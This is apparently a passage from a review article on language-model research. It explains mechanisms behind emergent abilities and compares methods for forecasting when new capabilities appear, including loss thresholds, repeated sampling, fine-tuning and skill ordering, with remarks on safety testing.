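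The Pythia results cover models with fewer than one billion parameters and fairly simple abilities. The artificial tasks use fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to use the content of the text to find the right position. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the explanation extends to larger models and more complex abilities.

Their finding that larger models learn earlier could be compatible with the equation for induction heads, which does not depend on model size. The heads may form at about the same time in all models, while smaller models take longer to use them well enough to make the right token the most probable one.

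### Hierarchical data as a common cause

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) looked for the origins of mechanisms in the training data. They trained the same 17-million-parameter transformer on two artificial languages. In one, the next token depended only on the few tokens before it, with fixed probabilities. In the other, a grammar divided documents into sections, paragraphs and sentences, and sentences into subjects, verbs and objects.

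During training on the grammar, induction heads appeared suddenly at around 6,000 steps, and function vectors became much stronger at about the same time. A function vector is an internal summary of a task, which researchers extract from a prompt with solved examples and insert into one without them. If the examples pair words with their opposites, inserting the vector makes the model more likely to give an opposite. Neither induction heads nor function vectors appeared during training on the simpler language.

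Rohweder and colleagues explain this with hidden variables that affect distant parts of a text. If a document's topic influences words on the first and last pages, a model with the lowest possible loss has to infer the topic from early text and retrieve it later, whatever the distance. To do this, it needs something like an induction head or a function vector. The argument describes a model near its optimum, so it does not predict when the mechanism will form.

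Rohweder and colleagues present hierarchy as sufficient but not necessary, and Edelman and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments support this caution. Those experiments used no grammar, but every sequence had its own hidden transition probabilities. Rohweder and colleagues' simpler language had the same probabilities everywhere, so a model could memorise them and gain nothing from copying. The important difference may be whether the context contains information that changes from one document to the next. Training a model on a simple language whose probabilities change with each document would test this explanation separately from hierarchy.

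They also report that the heads matched contexts of one to ten tokens equally well. This is weak evidence that the heads match long contexts, because a single token is usually enough to find the right position in a repeated random sequence. The score for longer contexts differs only in leaving out a few more positions at the start.

Their theory complicates the second requirement. If several components carry the same information, ablating one may cause another to compensate, which researchers call the Hydra effect, so an ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the component was unused. The theory assumes that training tends to spread work across components, which nobody has proved for transformers in general. Rohweder and colleagues' measurements don't settle the matter either, because they recorded how much the correct token's score fell when a layer was removed, which is closer to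 measuring dependence than compensation.

### Reasoning gained by reinforcement learning

Developers often train language models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. In a widely used method called GRPO, a solution's credit depends on how its score compares with the group's average. If two of eight solutions are right, a simple version gives +0.75 to each right one and −0.25 to each wrong one. Every token in a solution receives the same credit.

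*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) claims that reasoning improves in two overlapping phases. A model first becomes reliable at low-level steps such as arithmetic. Further gains then come from planning, such as trying another approach or checking an earlier step. On this view, the "aha moments" that developers have reported occur when a model discovers a new strategy.

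To measure planning, Wang and colleagues grouped similar phrases from successful solutions and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted every token in these phrases as planning and everything else as execution. As training continued, execution tokens became more predictable, and the planning phrases in most of the models became more varied. Accuracy and solution length rose at the same time.

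These phrases are a doubtful measure of planning. The published list contains "let's try a different angle", but also "so", "but", "now" and "okay". *STRIDE* (2026) shows that many frequent reasoning tokens occur in both right and wrong solutions, so frequency doesn't show which ones help. Longer solutions also have more room for varied phrases, which could produce part of the trend without better planning. Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the phrases at random and got nearly the same curves, but this doesn't test whether the phrases measure planning.

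Not every model went through both phases. In several models, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct, planning phrases became more varied from the start. Wang and colleagues suggest these models already had the low-level skills. Llama-3.1-8B-Base improved its low-level skills but never reached the second phase, and its performance stopped improving and then declined. Both exceptions are compatible with the theory, although it did not predict them.

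Wang and colleagues also changed the training signal with a method called HICRA. It increases each planning token's credit by 20% of that credit's absolute value, so +0.75 becomes +0.90 and −0.25 becomes −0.20. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 89.0% on MATH500 with HICRA and 83.0% with GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference between HICRA and GRPO ranged from −1.4 to +2.1 points across six tests. The results tables do not show variation between seeds. Giving the same bonus to an equal number of random tokens would test whether the choice of planning tokens matters.

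Of the four requirements, Wang and colleagues offer a possible predictive feature and an intervention on training, but they do not disable or patch an internal component. Zhilin Zhao suggests modelling the two phases with one variable for reliable execution and another for variety in planning, but gives no equations to predict when one phase follows the other.

### What reinforcement learning adds

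The phases are easier to check when a program can verify every step. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a transformer on an artificial grammar with rules such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right symbol. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed.

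The transformer first got better at applying single rules. From about 5,000 iterations, it increasingly combined them, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". Combined steps became more common than single ones at about 12,500 iterations. This supports the general idea that basic steps come first, but combining steps is not the same as planning, and the token limit directly rewarded combining them.

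Before reinforcement learning, the transformer solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it solved some problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the same share of shortening steps in the training data but made them follow one another less often, the transformer did not develop the combined steps in the same way. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have built new procedures from short chains that the original training had supplied.

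They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. Reinforcement learning again produced valid combined steps, including one that neither the demonstrations nor the training problems had required. The model applied that step correctly on seven of nine test circuits, while the version before reinforcement learning never did.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a different conclusion using a behavioural version of patching, in which a base model continues a solution from opening tokens written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. It concludes that the base model already had strong reasoning abilities but often failed to choose the critical tokens. However, the opening may contain the hardest part of the solution. Openings of equal length that stop before the key step would make a fairer test.

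The two conclusions can hold for different tasks, and tests inside the model could help show which one applies to a given task. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) identifies attention heads that are active after further training but not before it, and disables them to see whether reasoning gets worse. This is a suitable test of the second requirement if researchers also disable other heads for comparison. To meet the third, they would have to patch the new heads' activity into the original model as well.

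A model's performance can improve without the model forming a planning mechanism. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined the internal representations of a model that had learned a board game through reinforcement learning. The model represented how far the game had progressed, but its representations of forks, threats and winning sequences remained weak. It detected finished games almost perfectly from the first checkpoint and improved only gradually on other positions. The study concludes that the model learned to exploit cues without learning to plan.

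### One score, several mechanisms

Two models can get the same benchmark score in different ways. Zhilin Zhao notes that a transformer might learn from examples in a prompt by doing something like gradient descent, weighing possible tasks, or retrieving stored examples. The method it uses can depend on the training data, and several may compete within one model.

In the Markov-chain task, a network can predict the next symbol by counting symbols or by counting transitions. After the sequence A B B B A B B A, both methods make B the most probable next symbol, so a test made of such sequences would give them the same accuracy. After A B A B B A B A B, counting symbols makes B more probable, because B is five of the nine symbols, while counting transitions makes A more probable, because A followed B three times out of four. Only the second sequence can be used to tell which method a network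 uses.

A score can stay flat while the mechanism changes, and it may jump because the questions changed in a way that favours one mechanism over another. Investigators should include questions on which the candidate mechanisms give different answers, and repeat the ablations and patches on those questions separately. If disabling the induction heads ruins performance on made-up names but not on famous ones, the model is probably copying the made-up names from the prompt and recalling the famous ones from training.

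## Forecasting when an ability will appear

Someone who understands why an ability appeared should be able to forecast the next one. Forecasting is harder than explaining a jump afterwards, because only weaker models exist when the forecast is made, and they may all score at chance. The forecaster needs a quantity that is already changing in those models, such as the loss or a tiny success rate, and a reason to think it determines when the ability will appear.

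### Pretraining loss as the axis

Parameter count is an awkward basis for a forecast because a small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less. Pretraining loss reflects both model size and training data. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested whether models with the same loss have the same abilities.

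"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports on models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested roughly every 43 billion tokens. The 12 test datasets covered six kinds of task in each language, from general knowledge to exam questions. On a plot of scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. Another 28 models, with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, largely followed the same curves.

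On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar set of Chinese exams), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The shared threshold is less surprising for the two versions of GSM8K, which contain the same problems, than for exams and word problems, which seem to need different skills. Du and colleagues suggest that the four datasets are harder than the other eight, but this does not explain why their thresholds coincide.

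The scoring rule did not create the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the right option also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, here summed over all four options, improved earlier but got no better than 0.75 before the threshold. A model gets 0.75 by giving every option a probability of 25%, so the early improvement came from less extreme guesses.

Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. To turn a loss threshold η into a model size, they use a scaling law for a fixed amount of data:

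L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The ability should appear at

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A small error in the threshold η can greatly change the required size. With α = 0.3 and L∞ = 1.8, lowering η from 2.2 to 2.15 raises the required size by a factor of 1.6. With L∞ = 2.1, the same change raises it by a factor of 10, because the loss is close to its minimum.

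The formula also needs a value for the threshold η, which Du and colleagues found by testing models that had already crossed it. With that value, a developer can forecast when another model trained on the same data will begin to do well on MMLU. But a developer can't use loss alone to forecast when an ability that no model has yet will appear. One developer's threshold may also be useless to another, because loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it. Even with the same tokenizer and test text, the two versions of Llama 2 trained on Basque had almost the same loss but different test scores.

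### OpenAI's loss thresholds

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses, also called log-perplexities, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

The first and last columns below follow the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens.

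| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Already reached |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics begin |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative capabilities expected |

Small differences in loss per token add up over a long text. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability the model assigns to a typical 100-token passage rises by a factor of e^15, or about three million. But log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

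Only the last row of the table is a forecast, and it includes no test that a model should pass. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The match between 0.76 and new mathematics also describes something that had already happened.

OpenAI could make the forecast testable by choosing a set of unsolved problems with an automatic proof checker and stating the success rate it expects at a loss of 0.70. It would then give base models with losses of, say, 0.80, 0.76, 0.73 and 0.70 the same further training and the same number of tokens per attempt, and test them on the problems. If success rose steadily as loss fell, the ability would have improved without a threshold. If a model with a loss of 0.76 reached the stated rate after better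 reinforcement learning, the ability would not require a loss of 0.70.

The date of the next threshold is also uncertain. The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the later rate and 2.7 years at the earlier one.

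The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, part of the recent fall in OpenAI's loss is catching up. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR attributes some of the difference between the two companies to the flatness of OpenAI's earlier curve, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

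A change of tokenizer could also distort the trend. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens and the model gives the whole text the same probability as before, a loss of 0.90 per token becomes 1.00. That shift is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer that came with GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would avoid the problem.

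### Abilities that improve at a fixed loss

The larger problem for loss thresholds is that abilities can improve while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In between, developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

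In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but two broad indices of capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, showed no matching change. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. Getting better at this raises benchmark scores without lowering the base model's loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the related point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but not all of its later abilities.

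Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters for models whose weights are public. He took 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted

capability score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

The capability score was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Ivanov measured perplexity on text from after the models' training data ended and adjusted it for differences between tokenizers. The fit accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35 to 75%).

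If an ability needs ten more points on this index, models could therefore gain it in about 17 months with no improvement in loss. A loss threshold measured today would be too low for models with next year's post-training. The estimate is limited because release date is a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including any training aimed at the benchmarks, and because an average over many tests can't give the threshold for a single ability. Ivanov also isn't sure that the figure would hold for closed models. His results were similar on code and ordinary web text, which suggests that OpenAI's use of code is not the main weakness of its measure.

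### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

A forecaster can use the models' answers to the test itself instead of general loss, but this is difficult with multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem through the calculation of a score, using five model families and 12 benchmarks.

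The calculation begins with the log-probability that a model gives to the right option out of everything it could write. The tester converts this to a probability, divides it by the total probability of all the listed options, and counts the answer as correct if the right option has the largest share. For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result of each step followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the division, this fell to about 40% of questions. The correlations were weaker still for accuracy. Using the Brier score instead did not restore the correlation lost in the division.

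The difficulty lies in the wrong options, as this invented question shows:

| Probability | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Best wrong option, first case | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Best wrong option, second case | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

In both cases, the right option's probability doubles from one model to the next. The third model gets the question right in the first case, but all three models get it wrong in the second. Someone who extended only the top row could not tell whether the third model would get the question right.

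Averaging over many questions does not remove this uncertainty, because a shift in probability from one wrong option to another can change some answers but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each option on each question separately. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which might help. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of a wrong one could vary by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether such forecasts would work.

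The log-probability of the right answer is the easiest score to extrapolate, but on a multiple-choice test it is a poor guide to accuracy. The gap between the right option's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong option is a better guide, but its trend is harder to extrapolate.

### Extending a low success rate

Open-ended questions have no listed options that compete with each other. Hu and colleagues sample a model's answers repeatedly, a method they call PassUntil, to measure success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. A forecaster can then extend the trend in those rates. Their forecasts for the largest model were off by 0.05% of the measured value on HumanEval and by 19% on Emoji Movie.

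The forecast extends the formula e^(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters. Suppose a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model with 1 billion succeeds once in 1,000. The formula then gives success rates of 1.6% at 10 billion parameters, 8% at 100 billion and 22% at 1 trillion. If the smaller model's true rate is 3 in 100,000, the forecast for 1 trillion falls to 13%, and a test that stops after one or two successes could easily miss that difference. Sampling until there are 25 successes would take many more attempts but make the forecast steadier.

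Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) extrapolated benchmark scores directly in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They found that log accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in the training budget when every model has the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. They report that their method extrapolates better than an earlier approach.

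For example, suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 40% when training compute grows tenfold. The negative logarithm of accuracy falls from 1.20 to 0.92, which is 0.76 times its earlier value. Another tenfold increase should multiply it by 0.76 again, giving an accuracy of 50%. This prediction assumes that the ratio of training data to parameters stays constant, because a developer who doubled the parameters without adding data would be on a different curve.

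This curve is nearly the same as Hu and colleagues', but it uses the training budget instead of model size. Both methods assume that the next model will follow the same curve as the models already tested. There is no slope to extend if the smaller models score at chance on a multiple-choice test, and the old slope will be wrong if a new mechanism takes over. Hu and colleagues tested the learning of unusual rules on eight tasks. Performance on five of them improved faster than the formula allowed, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. If an ability is dangerous, underestimating it is worse than overestimating it.

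### Fine-tuning to bring the threshold forward

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, proposed a way to forecast an ability using models that still score at chance. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, can make the ability appear in a model that would otherwise be too weak to show it. They fine-tuned models on different amounts of data, recorded how far each amount moved the threshold at which the ability appears, and fitted a formula to predict the threshold with ordinary prompts.

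In a hypothetical example, an ability appears at a loss of 2.6 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.5 after 1,000 and at 2.4 after 100. To predict when it will appear with prompting alone, the forecaster has to decide how many fine-tuning examples a prompt is equivalent to. On this trend, the threshold should be 2.3 if a prompt is equivalent to ten examples and 2.2 if it is equivalent to one. The forecaster has to estimate that equivalence by fitting the available data, so fine-tuning on very small sets is important.

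Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, a commonsense test and a grammar test, using open models that already showed the jumps. In some cases, they could predict from small models whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. A fourfold range is useful for planning the next training run, but it is smaller than the 14-fold gap in compute between GPT-3's two largest models.

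The method assumes that fine-tuning a small model brings out the same ability that larger models will later show when prompted. Fine-tuning might instead teach a shortcut that works on that dataset or, on a multiple-choice test, just the answer format. Testing the fine-tuned models on questions of a different form would help rule this out. The forecast is better supported if the internal components that matter in the fine-tuned small model also matter in the prompted large one.

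### Extending easy and hard questions separately

Wu and Lo's finding that scores on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions suggests another way to forecast. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, fits separate curves to the easy and hard scores of models below the threshold. It then extends both curves and combines them into a forecast for the whole test. The method is meant to predict where the rise will occur and the scores after it, while the overall score is still flat.

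The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In the earlier example with four models, a quadratic curve through the first three easy scores predicts 0.45 for the fourth model, and one through the first three hard scores predicts 0.35, so the overall score would remain at 0.40. The fourth model actually scored 0.70 and 0.50, or 0.60 overall. The first three easy scores did not show that the next one would turn upwards.

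More models can help if some of them already show the turn. Otherwise, the forecaster has to assume that the turn will come, by analogy with double descent or other tasks. Wu and Lo also tested the method on jumps whose positions they already knew. A forecaster who doesn't know where the threshold is can't use it to choose which models to fit. That forecaster should check how much the forecast changes without the last one or two models.

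### The order in which models learn

The order in which abilities appear may be easier to forecast than their timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, published in April 2026, proposes that language models follow an implicit curriculum, meaning that different models acquire skills in a similar order. It reports a rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. Ten models are enough to form 45 pairs, so many of the pairs probably share a model and should not count as 45 independent tests.

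The usual rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of skills and d is the difference between a skill's positions in the two models' lists. With ten skills, a correlation of 0.81 means that a skill typically moves by about 1.8 places. If the learning times roughly follow bell curves, two models will agree on which of two randomly chosen skills comes first about 81% of the time. Skills far apart in the list will rarely swap, while neighbours often will.

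A stable order makes sense if skills depend on one another or, as in the quantization model, if models learn common skills before rare ones. Both reasons suggest that the order could change with the training data. It can also depend on the question format, since a model may master one format much later than another. The order of a list that mixes formats may therefore reflect differences in format more than differences in skill.

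The order in which abilities appear is not enough to predict when the next one will appear. If arithmetic appears before code repair in several models, a new model that has just learned arithmetic may learn code repair soon or much later. A forecaster could combine the order with the loss at which each skill appeared in an earlier model of the same family. An ability that no model has had can't be placed in the order, although its likely prerequisites might be.

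### What each method needs

The methods suit different situations, and the first question for a forecaster is whether any existing model has the ability.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | A related model that has already crossed it | New data, tokenizer or post-training |
| Repeated sampling | An automatic checker and some rare successes | Multiple-choice tests, or a new mechanism with a faster rate of improvement |
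| Power law for accuracy | Scores above chance and a constant ratio of tokens to parameters | Models still at chance |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of the task and weights that the forecaster can train | More than about four times the compute, or shortcuts learned in fine-tuning |
| Easy and hard slices | Enough models to show a bend in each slice | A turn that lies beyond the last model |
| Order of learning | Other models that have acquired the same skills | New abilities, exact dates and skills close together in the order |

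For a task with a checker, repeated sampling is the best method to try first because it measures the ability directly and uses the fewest assumptions. Fine-tuning is more useful when even 100,000 attempts produce no success. When both methods are possible, agreement between them is stronger evidence for a forecast than a close fit from either one, because they rely on different assumptions.

All these forecasts should also allow for differences between random seeds. If half the runs at the next size will score 80% and half will score 0%, a forecast of 40% would match the average but not the score of any model. In that case, forecasters should give the probability that a run succeeds.

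### Warning signs in weaker models

Safety tests often depend on a weaker model showing some sign of a dangerous ability before a stronger one fully has it. A score of zero on a test with few attempts provides little reassurance. Suppose a model writes a working exploit for a software vulnerability once in 100,000 attempts. A test with 100 attempts will almost certainly find none, but someone who can make 100,000 attempts and check them automatically has a 63% chance of getting at least one working exploit.

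Testers should also fine-tune the weaker model if they can do so safely. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and it shows what a user with access to the weights might achieve. Testers should give the weaker model the best available tools and reasoning methods too, because testing the base model alone can miss abilities that reinforcement learning will add at the same loss.

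This last point limits what developers can achieve by capping loss. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Ivanov calculates that, if his estimate also held for the leading closed models, a cap on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress. Developers would still have to retest their models after each improvement in post-training.

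A simpler skill can serve as a warning of a dangerous ability if it reliably appears first. With the rank correlation of 0.81, a randomly chosen pair of skills would appear in the opposite order about one time in five. Three independent warning skills would all appear too late less than 1% of the time, but skills learned from the same data are unlikely to be independent. It is safer to choose a skill that the dangerous ability needs, and to confirm by ablation that disabling the skill also disables the ability.

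How much time a warning gives depends on the pace of training. If a sign appears when the loss is 0.02 above the dangerous threshold, developers have about 11 months at OpenAI's earlier rate and less than seven weeks at its 2026 rate. A single large training run could close that gap between two scheduled tests. If the next model will use ten times as much compute and the forecasting method works only for increases of up to four times, the developer should test checkpoints during the run and decide beforehand what result would lead them to stop it.
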